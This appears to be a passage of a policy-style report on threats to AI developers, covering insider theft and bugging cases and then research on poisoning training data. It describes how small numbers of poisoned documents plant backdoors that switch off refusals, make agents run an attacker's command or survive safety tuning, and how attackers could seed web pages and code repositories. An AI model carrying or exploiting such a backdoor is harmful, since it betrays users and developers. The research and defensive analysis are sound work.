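Luck played a large part in the discovery the indictment describes. On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to another personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator he had wanted evidence of his work and signed a statement saying he had deleted the material, but did not mention the earlier uploads. Soon afterwards he downloaded the stolen trade secrets from his cloud account to his own computer, and on 26 December he resigned.

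Three days later Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing. It cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the year of uploads. Camera footage showed who had been using his badge. The FBI searched his home in January 2024, and a grand jury indicted him in March.

Google had records of the theft, but nobody examined them closely until Ding gave the company another reason to suspect him. If he had skipped the December upload and stayed away from the conference, he might well have left with everything he had taken.

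### The verdict and the acquittal

At the trial in January 2026, prosecutors divided the stolen material into seven categories of trade secret and charged both crimes for each category. Grant Fondo, Ding's lawyer, told the jury that nothing showed his client had meant to use the documents for his start-up or for the Chinese government. Fondo said Ding had apparently intended for months "to do stuff that he never actually did". After an 11-day trial, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The FBI's Roman Rozhavsky called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

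The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. Chhabria first rejected other challenges to the verdict, including a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent (Eslinger, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*, 2026). On 29 June he refused an acquittal or a new trial but left open whether prosecutors had proved that Ding intended to benefit China's government (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the seven theft counts stand.

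The problem was that Ding took the documents between May 2022 and April 2023, while the best evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September 2023 or later. Chhabria had said at a hearing in June that it was very hard to infer someone's intent in April from what he did in September or October. In the ruling he added that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to be affiliated with the government. He wrote that by the autumn of 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

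Prosecutors responded that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies from the start, in May 2022. They also argued that the December 2023 download, which came after he had approached the state, was part of the same continuing crime. But Chhabria did not see how moving stolen files was a second theft, and he said the government had never presented it to the jury as one. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences" at trial.

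Juries often infer an earlier intention from later conduct. If a man steals a ladder on Monday and burgles a house with it on Tuesday, few jurors would doubt why he took it. Here at least four months separated Ding's last upload from the first strong evidence of intent, and Zhisuan could have sold its services to private customers. The ruling seems right on those facts, but it makes the result depend heavily on when Ding copied the documents. The same evidence might have supported a conviction if he had copied them in October.

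Adams and Brown (2026) also note in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's incompetence can weaken the proof of intent. A thief who achieves little has few dealings with a government that prosecutors can show a jury.

### The sentence and what followed

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. He also fined Ding $25,000 and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in compensation for losses. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement. They said that he was the main carer for his eight-year-old son, that Zhisuan no longer operated and that he might have to leave the United States, where he is a permanent resident.

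Ding's sentence was short for a theft the judge called "systematic" and "brazen", but NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that it exceeded the standard range of zero to six months. Federal sentencing guidelines for theft depend mainly on the financial loss, and a range that low suggests that the court attributed little measurable loss to the theft. Google still had all its documents, and no competitor is known to have built anything from them.

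Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, covering five entities according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The government can impose sanctions without convincing a jury, so they do not fill the gap in the criminal case.

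Feith's testimony for a hearing on 2 September still cited the January conviction for economic espionage as a warning about insiders, without mentioning that a judge had overturned it 13 days earlier. He also asked what had changed at companies and in government after the theft, which is still a fair question. The case supports his concern about weak monitoring, but it is poor evidence that Beijing is placing spies in American AI companies.

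### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen with an American green card, joined OpenAI in July 2025 and worked on its product team. In the autumn of 2026, staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day.

The Justice Department identified the device as a Seeed Studio XIAO ESP32-S3, a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, a detachable camera sensor and a memory card, according to The National (2026). The board's Chinese origin is not evidence of who the recordings were for, since hobbyists worldwide buy such boards cheaply online.

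Prosecutors charged him only with intercepting oral communications, a crime that carries up to five years in prison. They would not have to prove that he recorded a trade secret or meant to help anyone. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

A prosecutor said in court that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens of meetings at OpenAI. According to a filing of 23 November, he had sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and kept AI-generated transcripts of some. He also appeared to have uploaded at least some of the files to Dropbox, an online storage service. His phone held a photograph of what looked like the confidential terms of a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer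 likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

The Justice Department says security footage from 5 October shows him planting a device. The OpenAI recordings that prosecutors describe date from September, so if both dates are right, the recording began before the footage was taken.

### Alfozan's Saudi contacts

Prosecutors say Alfozan was often in touch with people connected to the Saudi government while he was making the recordings. Their 25 November motion describes WhatsApp messages with a member of the royal family about AI projects in the kingdom, and others with the communications ministry. In May 2026 the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he replied "100", according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

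The quoted messages read like an attempt to persuade an engineer to come home. Saudi Arabia is spending heavily on AI, so its officials have an obvious reason to court Saudi engineers at American companies. No one in the quoted messages asks him to record anything or acknowledges receiving a file. His lawyer says that he has no special or covert ties to the Saudi government and that he gave investigators access to his phone.

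In the week before the 23 November filing, prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. At a hearing on 24 November, one of them said they had certainly found "trade-secret material on his computer". Both statements can be true because possessing such material is not automatically theft, but they show that the case was unsettled.

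The main issue in the bail dispute has been whether Alfozan would flee. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reported that on 19 October the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, found a "significant" risk that he would and ordered him held. The Saudi government had offered to pay a "possibly limitless" share of his bail and had bought one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for his wife and child.

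Help from a foreign government does not necessarily mean that a defendant is its agent. The Oregonian reported in 2019 that the Saudi government had paid bail for Saudi students accused of ordinary crimes in the United States, several of whom then disappeared. It is therefore reasonable to fear that a defendant who receives such help will flee, but the help is weak evidence of espionage.

Tse changed his mind on 24 November. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. He set a $1 million bond, with Alfozan to provide $500,000 and three friends to guarantee the rest. Alfozan had to wear a GPS monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the San Francisco area's court district. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the order, and it scheduled a hearing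 for 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026).

That headline goes beyond the charge. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also went beyond it, though less so, when he said the case had national security implications. He may well be right, because at least one recording reportedly captured a meeting with representatives of a foreign government. What OpenAI tells one government could interest many others, regardless of who made the recording or why.

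On the public evidence, Alfozan could fit several rows of the table. If the allegations are true, he may have recorded the meetings for Saudi officials, to improve his chances of a senior job in Riyadh, to start a company or for some private reason. Neither he nor his lawyers have publicly claimed that he was exposing wrongdoing. His first lawyer, William Pernik, called the allegations out of character and complained that his client's birthplace had attracted the most attention. His birthplace has certainly made people think of spying first, whereas they would have suspected an American-born engineer with the same 540 recordings of helping a competitor or planning to sell a book.

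Timing, which defeated the espionage charges against Ding, would help prosecutors if they brought such charges here. The alleged contact with the Saudi royal family began before the September recordings, so they would not have to rely on inferences from later events. They would still need evidence connecting the contacts to the recordings, such as a request, a payment or a transcript sent to Riyadh, and would have to show that the recorded conversations contained trade secrets. Chhabria would be hard to persuade, having already questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody without evidence of a more serious crime.

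### When the files go to a competitor

The dispute between xAI and OpenAI involves the same kind of conduct but no foreign state. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. It alleged he had sold about $7 million of xAI shares, copied confidential files about its Grok models and later admitted taking some. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order protects the files while a case proceeds but does not decide whether anyone stole them.

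The next month xAI sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of hiring staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 the judge dismissed the complaint because xAI had said too little about what OpenAI itself had done wrong, and an employer isn't responsible for theft merely because a new recruit brings stolen files. The judge allowed xAI to file a new version.

If the allegations against the engineer are true, his conduct was much like Ding's. Both worked on valuable systems, copied files and had another job in view. If the engineer had been leaving for a laboratory controlled by a foreign government, and had known that government would benefit, prosecutors could have charged him with economic espionage for the same act. The harm to xAI might have been no greater. A domestic rival that can use the files at once may hurt the owner more than a foreign one that lacks the chips to use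 them.

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* distinguishes between a commercial buyer in China and the Chinese government in Ding's case. Some security officials regard the distinction as naive because Chinese law lets the state demand a company's help. But if that possibility were enough, every theft for a Chinese company would be economic espionage, which Chhabria's reading of the law does not allow.

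### What the official count measures

Two criminal cases are too few to show how common spying is at AI developers, especially since neither has established a link to a state. Larger counts exist, but they don't measure spying at AI developers.

The best-known count of foreign attempts comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which recorded about 2,900 in fiscal 2025. The agency oversees roughly 10,000 companies with security clearances, so this is about one attempt a year for every three or four companies. The true average must be higher, because the count includes only approaches that employees notice and report.

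These are attempts rather than thefts, and one buyer who sends a suspicious enquiry to 50 companies could produce 50 reports. Successful recruitment may go unreported because the recruit has good reason to keep quiet. Most of the companies are defence contractors, and an AI developer or data supplier that does no classified work has no duty to report to the agency. The 7% rise on the year before could reflect more spying, better reporting or a few unusually active recruiters.

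Counts of prosecutions can also overstate spying, because some accusations turn out to be wrong or impossible to prove. In 2015 prosecutors charged Xi Xiaoxing, a physicist at Temple University, with sending restricted technology to China, then dropped the case after experts explained that his drawings showed a different device. The Justice Department also spent years pursuing the Pangang Group, the first Chinese state-owned enterprise it had charged with economic espionage, over a method of making white pigment. It abandoned the charges in the middle of the trial and cannot bring them again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. A tally of charges would include both cases, along with Ding's seven espionage counts.

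### Whether many more spies are undetected

People who know the industry suspect that the public cases are a small fraction of the total. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that he was sure people were trying to steal AI companies' secrets and that they might be succeeding. The suspicion is plausible, but the number of caught cases cannot show whether it is correct, because that number depends on both how many spies there are and how likely each one is to be caught. Nobody knows either figure.

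No court appears to have convicted anyone of spying on a frontier AI developer under a state's direction. The table shows how many such spies there would have to be before the lack of convictions became surprising (less than 5% likely). It assumes that each spy runs the same risk of conviction, independently of the others.

| Chance that each spy is caught and convicted | Number of spies at which zero convictions becomes surprising |
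| --- | --- |
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The lack of convictions is quite reassuring if the authorities catch half of all spies. If they catch only one in a hundred, there could be a couple of hundred spies or none. Anyone who claims that the industry is full of undetected spies, or nearly free of them, is therefore making an assumption about the chance of detection.

The Ding case suggests that an employee who stole secrets from Google in 2022 and 2023 had a fairly low chance of being caught. Ding copied documents for a year, and Google learned of it only after he made further mistakes. Alfozan, if the charges are true, recorded dozens of meetings before anyone found the recording device behind the television. Both allegedly kept the material on their own devices, which a trained agent would probably avoid.

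There is stronger historical evidence for the suspicion. During and after the Second World War, American codebreakers in the Venona project decrypted some of the Soviet Union's secret cables. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr counted 349 people in the United States who, according to the decrypted cables, had covert ties to Soviet intelligence. Investigators never identified about half of them. They did identify Theodore Hall, a physicist who had passed on atomic bomb secrets from Los Alamos. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but the government never charged him, partly because it did not want to reveal the decrypts in court. A count of convictions in 1951 would have missed nearly all of these people. However, the Soviet Union could draw on many committed American communists at the time, so the ratio of hidden to convicted spies cannot be applied to AI companies.

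Without decrypted messages like the Venona cables, companies could still learn something from random checks. If a developer picked 200 employees with sensitive access at random and examined a year of their file transfers as thoroughly as Google eventually examined Ding's, it could estimate how common bulk copying is without relying on anyone having made a mistake. The search would miss an engineer who remembers the important results and describes them in conversation, and it would subject 200 people, nearly all of them presumably innocent, to an intrusive inquiry.

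Another method, which biologists use to estimate fish populations, compares two independent ways of finding offenders. Suppose network monitoring identifies ten insiders who took secrets, reports from colleagues identify eight, and four people are on both lists. Monitoring has caught half of the people colleagues reported. If it also caught half of all offenders, there were 20 in total, of whom 14 are known and six are not. A well-trained spy tries to avoid both kinds of detection, so the estimate would probably be too low.

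A rival's sudden progress is much weaker evidence. If a Chinese laboratory reproduces an unpublished American method, it may have got the method from a spy, but it may also have hired someone who remembered it, distilled a model or worked it out independently. Defectors and intercepted messages are better evidence because they can identify the person and reveal what the intelligence service received. Governments usually keep such evidence secret, so the rest of the industry has to decide how far to trust officials who say that the problem is worse than it looks.

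## What poisoned training data can do to a model

Unlike Linwei Ding, who took documents out of Google, someone who poisons training data tampers with a developer's model, often without entering the company's offices. Researchers have repeatedly poisoned training data in controlled experiments, so there is good evidence of what it does to small and medium-sized models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a frontier model.

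### What counts as poisoning

Data poisoning differs from ordinary bad data in being deliberate. The web is full of outdated medical advice, mislabelled photographs and deadpan jokes, and models learn errors from them. A developer that finds a false claim about a drug in its data often can't tell whether a saboteur or a crank wrote it. But accidental errors tend to vary and partly cancel out, while an attacker's examples all train the model toward the same result.

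A chatbot can also repeat a falsehood that it finds by searching the web during a conversation. This doesn't change the model's weights, and the problem ends once someone removes the page. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that one attack of this kind, PoisonedRAG, succeeded more than 90% of the time with only five malicious documents per question.

Someone who can edit a model's finished weights doesn't need to poison its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that researchers planted false biomedical facts in a model by changing 1.1% of its weights, without hurting its performance on other biomedical tasks. But this requires access to the file that a developer guards most closely, whereas poisoning requires only a way to get text into the training data.

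### The damage an attacker can aim for

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for American policymakers, calls an attack sabotage if it makes a model less capable and subversion if it makes the model serve the attacker. In most experiments on subversion, researchers plant either errors on a chosen subject or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger.

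| Effect | Example | Who meets it | What standard tests show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General loss of quality | The model predicts all text slightly worse | Every user | Lower scores, if the loss is large enough |
| Error on a chosen subject | False claims about one vaccine | Anyone who asks about it | Usually nothing |
| Backdoor | The model produces nonsense after a certain phrase | Only people whose input contains the phrase | Nothing, unless a tester happens to use the phrase |

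### General loss of quality

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupt. They compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 50 means roughly that the model does no better than if it were guessing among 50 equally likely tokens (words or pieces of words). The relative increase in perplexity, Δ, approximately followed the formula

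Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

The exponent a determines how much harm a small share of poisoned data does. If a is 2, an attacker with a tenth of the poison does a hundredth of the damage, and if a is 0.5, the same attacker does about a third. Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent should generally be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the poisoned share, but their experiments gave exponents that were not whole numbers.

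Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare, extreme examples, which carry much of what a model can learn. A training method that limits the influence of such examples keeps out some poison but also loses some information. In a simplified model that they could solve exactly, the best compromise gives an exponent of q/(q + 2) if the model grows in step with its data, and 2 − 2/q if data is far more plentiful. A higher q means that extreme examples are rarer. With q = 2, the two exponents are 0.5 and 1, so small amounts of poison do more harm than the smooth theory predicts. Large language models may behave this way for the same reason, but that is still only a hypothesis.

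Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poisoned data than studies of backdoors do because they were measuring overall quality. They also compared each poisoned model with a twin trained on clean data, which a frontier developer could hardly afford to train. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage fairly easy to detect with benchmarks (standard tests) and performance monitoring. A large loss of quality would certainly show up, but a developer might attribute a small one to an ordinary disappointing training run.

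### Errors on a chosen subject

False claims about one subject in training data can do harm without lowering a model's test scores. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025) describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text. Researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text made harmful medical errors more often than clean models, yet scored equally well on the usual medical benchmarks. NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, attributes the vulnerability to the models' dependence on unverified text from the web.

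A benchmark contains a limited set of questions, so it can easily miss errors on subjects it hardly covers. Obscure subjects are probably also easier to corrupt, because an attacker who wants to mislead people about a little-known drug, for example, has fewer true statements to outweigh. In The Pile, common terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure appear most often, while the names of specific drugs are among the rarest, according to the supplementary figures for *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*.

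Such errors can survive the tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) studied models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They poisoned 0.1% of the data for pre-training, the long stage before tuning, and kept the tuning data clean. The poison favoured one product over another in 50 comparisons and promoted wrong answers to 50 factual questions. After tuning, the models still leaned towards the attacker's answers more than clean models did, and one answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

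In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues got a much weaker result with models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They tried to bias the models towards one company over another, for example Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the largest model favoured the attacker's choice in 71.5% of comparisons before tuning, against 52.5% for a clean model. After tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. The smallest model kept about 40% of the bias after tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

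If that trend continued, ordinary tuning would remove this kind of bias from a frontier model. But some of Zhang and colleagues' models were larger than any in that trend and still kept some of their bias. The two groups used different tuning data and different comparisons, so it is hard to say which result better predicts what would happen in a frontier model.

### Why a few examples can be enough

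Poisoned texts about a familiar subject compete with thousands of other texts that push the model's weights the other way. A backdoor's trigger hardly ever occurs in normal text, so the poisoned texts that contain it face little competition. Even if a developer adds billions of clean documents, they won't teach the model to respond normally to the trigger unless some of them contain it.

If this reasoning is right, the number of poisoned examples should matter more than their share of the data. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of that idea.

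Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger to harmless nonsense. They also tried half and double the usual amount of text for the two smaller sizes. They repeated every combination three times, training 72 models in total.

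The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 already means visibly garbled text. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

### The arithmetic of 250 documents

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up about 0.00016% of its training data.

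Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. That is roughly 620 times as many documents as they used.

| Model's parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
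| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 154,800 |

The gap between a 0.1% share and 250 documents widens as collections grow. In a collection of 10 trillion tokens, a 0.1% share would be about 6 million documents. If 250 were still enough, one person could write them, but the experiments used far smaller collections.

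### How far the result reaches

Souly and colleagues found that, in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, the number of poisoned examples also mattered most for a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. The model needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many into one batch, the group of texts used for a single adjustment of the weights. They suspect that a backdoor takes a certain number of successive adjustments to form, however many poisoned examples each one uses.

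They also fine-tuned finished chatbots (trained them further on a small, specialised dataset) so that a trigger switched off their refusals of harmful requests. For one chatbot, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Their paper leaves open whether backdoors from pre-training survive realistic tuning and whether more complex behaviour takes more examples. Anthropic's summary adds that the pattern may not hold for larger models. Banerjee and Aarne are less cautious, writing that the result suggests a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a fairer reading, that the experiment makes poisoning more plausible but doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

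### Backdoors and later tuning

Nearly every commercial model is tuned after pre-training, so a backdoor that tuning removes does little harm. Zhang and colleagues planted three backdoors during pre-training, and two survived tuning. One made the models produce nonsense, and it survived even when only 0.001% of the pre-training data was poisoned, or one million of 100 billion tokens. The other made the models repeat private instructions. Safety tuning overwrote the third, which was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, but its trigger still often made their output incoherent.

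*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar success for defenders. Poisoning about 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests stopped it from refusing more than 90% of such requests when they contained the trigger. A round of clean preference tuning, the stage that uses human ratings, then deactivated the backdoor.

Dishonest ratings can corrupt preference tuning. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) found that one popular method, which learns directly from the ratings, picked up harmful behaviour when as little as 0.5% of the data was poisoned. Methods that first train a separate model to score the answers did so only when at least 4% was poisoned.

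In the most worrying experiment so far, Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, October 2026) trained agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data and kept all the later training clean. The finished agents would run a command of the attacker's choice on the user's machine when they met a trigger, which was either a rare string of characters or ordinary text that the victim's computer might naturally contain, depending on the run. The table shows the share of test prompts on which an agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

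| Agent's parameters | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Allowing 32 attempts is reasonable because an agent in daily use gets many chances to go wrong, but it may overstate the backdoor's reliability. An agent could reach 92.7% with an average success rate of only about 8% per attempt. Preference tuning, which had deactivated the other backdoor, left this one almost unchanged. The agents almost never produced the command when the trigger was absent. The backdoor didn't show up in general benchmarks either. Before tuning, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

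Small amounts of poison can plant complex behaviour, but a reliable backdoor of this kind seems to take far more. In the experiment, the largest agent still sometimes ran the command when the poisoned share was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. The 0.1% share came to 100 million tokens, about 240 times the poison in 250 documents. All three model sizes trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share made the difference.

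Tuning probably works best against behaviour that it directly contradicts. Safety data contains many examples of refusing harmful requests, so tuning on it counteracts a backdoor that switches refusals off. The data is unlikely to contain anything about one odd trigger and one command. The same explanation fits the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2024, which wrote insecure code when triggered and continued to do so after safety training. It doesn't fit Graf and colleagues' result, because they tuned on general chat and safety material, and this still removed most of the bias between companies.

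### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data during fine-tuning can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Developers have generally expected clean data to dilute poison or, at worst, make no difference. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German words, for a user called Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

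Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the task and the name always appear together, so training can't separate their effects and by default links German to the task. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only explanation for the German in the poisoned lists.

The effect also appeared in more ordinary data. When the poison was outdated bird names, clean examples raised the share of 19th-century-style answers from 8.1% to 71.9% on prompts containing the trigger. When the poison was examples of gaming a test, clean examples raised the rate of broadly harmful answers from 6.7% to 15.7%. The clean examples had to resemble the poisoned ones, since unrelated data did not produce the effect by itself.

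### Filtering the data

Developers already filter web text for quality, which removes some poison by accident. Graf and colleagues put poisoned comments into copies of real web pages and ran them through an openly documented set of filters. About 5.5% of the poisoned pages survived, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments, so the filters were evidently removing poor pages regardless of the poison.

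Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed nonsense strings but preserved about two thirds of the biased claims. Zhang and colleagues expected similar results from other filters. A check for improbable text may catch nonsense, but a false statement in fluent English has no obvious feature for a filter to detect.

Poisoned documents can be so rare that even an accurate filter flags mostly clean ones. Suppose a collection has 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches all 250 but wrongly flags one clean document in a thousand. The filter then flags about 260,000 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. The developer could delete them all and lose only about 0.1% of the collection, but its staff could not read them all to find out whether anyone had attacked.

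Even a mediocre filter would make the attack harder. One that caught 60% of 250 poisoned documents would leave 100, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' experiments, though an attacker who expected the filter would plant more.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that can survive such defences. Mixing in clean data can weaken the attack, but the defender needs a large amount of trusted data. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that this may not work when the clean data closely resembles the poison. The results also mean that a developer could test a suspicious dataset by itself, find nothing wrong, and then accidentally create a backdoor by combining it with a harmless one.

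Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive copies of a web page and treating newly added comments as higher risk. This method would not depend on recognising poisoned text by its wording, but they did not test it.

### Looking for triggers

Testers who don't know the trigger can't practically try every possibility. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^15 three-token phrases, and testing a million of them a second would take about 32 years.

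Testing phrases that resemble the trigger may not reveal a backdoor either. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, such phrases rarely set it off. Broader triggers are easier to find. In Clarke and colleagues' work, a prompt that only approximated the trigger brought out some of the harmful answers, and in Hu and colleagues' study, the ordinary-text trigger worked in variations that the poisoned data did not contain. Users are also more likely to set off a broad trigger by accident, which gives the developer another chance to learn of the backdoor.

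Researchers hope to find backdoors by examining a model's weights and internal activity instead of guessing trigger phrases. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, lists the reliability of such methods as an open question. It also proposes that developers plant several triggers of their own, train the model to ignore them, and see whether it then ignores the attacker's trigger too.

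### Auditing and repairing the trained model

An audit checks a model's answers and weights for signs that someone has corrupted it. Banerjee and Aarne consider audits significantly underdeveloped, along with the other defences they review. Forethought is slightly more optimistic about detecting a model that always acts in an attacker's interest, without needing a trigger. It thinks tests of the model's answers could probably reveal this today, though perhaps not once models become better at hiding things.

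If an audit finds a problem, the developer can continue training on clean data. In Souly and colleagues' language experiment, at least 1,700 more steps of this training slowly weakened the backdoor. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data, and they could not explain the pattern. Training a new model from scratch is more reliable but very expensive, and it works only if the developer can identify and remove the poisoned data.

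Checking a poisoned model's answers can limit the harm even if the model hasn't been repaired. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, researchers compared answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships, and caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This method suits fields where experts have already catalogued the facts, but many questions have no such database to check against.

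Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. Developers have this advantage only if they have kept a record of what they trained on. An attacker who learns how the filters work can design documents to pass them, so Forethought suggests that companies may have to keep their filters and audit methods secret, even from most of their own staff.

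### What remains untested at frontier scale

The largest model in these pre-training experiments had 13 billion parameters. DeepSeek's R1, which is no longer a leading model, has 671 billion, though it uses only a fraction of them for each token. Extrapolating to larger models is risky because the effect of model size varied between experiments. As models grew, the command backdoor became stronger, the nonsense backdoor stayed about the same, and tuning removed more of the bias between companies. Frontier developers also tune their models far more extensively than any of these researchers did.

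Banerjee and Aarne cite one example from a large commercial model, DeepSeek's R1. In 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and users could then get around the model's safeguards. Nobody outside DeepSeek can train an otherwise identical model without that text, so it is hard to show that the text was the cause.

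In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed a better test, in which a developer would deliberately put harmless backdoors into one of its own large training runs, using several different shares of poisoned data. At the end of the run, it would check which backdoors still worked. This would add little cost because the developer is already paying for the run. No frontier developer appears to have published the results of such a test.

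## How a state could reach training data

Most poisoning experiments begin with the poisoned text already in the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that hundreds of papers had assumed an attacker could put it there, and asked whether one really could.

Pre-training data comes largely from the open web, so outsiders can add to it. Data for later tuning is mostly private, and Banerjee and Aarne conclude that an attacker usually needs an insider to reach it.

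### Five routes

| Route | Access the attacker needs | Who might notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public web pages | A website, or an account on someone else's | Readers and moderators, then the developer's filters |
| Public code repositories | A free account | Programmers who use the code, and the company that hosts it |
| Purchased datasets | Control of the seller, or of someone who works there | The seller's staff, and the buyer if it samples what it bought |
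| Labelling contractors | A job as a rater, or influence over several raters | Supervisors who compare raters' answers |
| Data the developer has already checked | Permission to change files in the developer's storage | Colleagues, if the system logs changes and someone reads the log |

Planting text on the public web is the route that takes the fewest resources and is the easiest to deny. Staheli told a US commission (*Diane Staheli Testimony*, 2026) that an attacker could write blog posts, forum threads or social media posts that look legitimate and blend in with everything else a crawler collects. But the attacker can't know whether the developer will collect a particular page, whether it will pass the filters or whether it will affect the model as intended. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray".

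Planting code in public repositories involves the same guesswork. People who run the code may find a planted flaw, though an unused repository gets no such scrutiny. In a fictional scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, Chinese intelligence officers in 2028 break into an American developer to learn how its filters work, then fill public repositories with code that will pass them. Such a theft could make a cheap and unreliable attack much more reliable.

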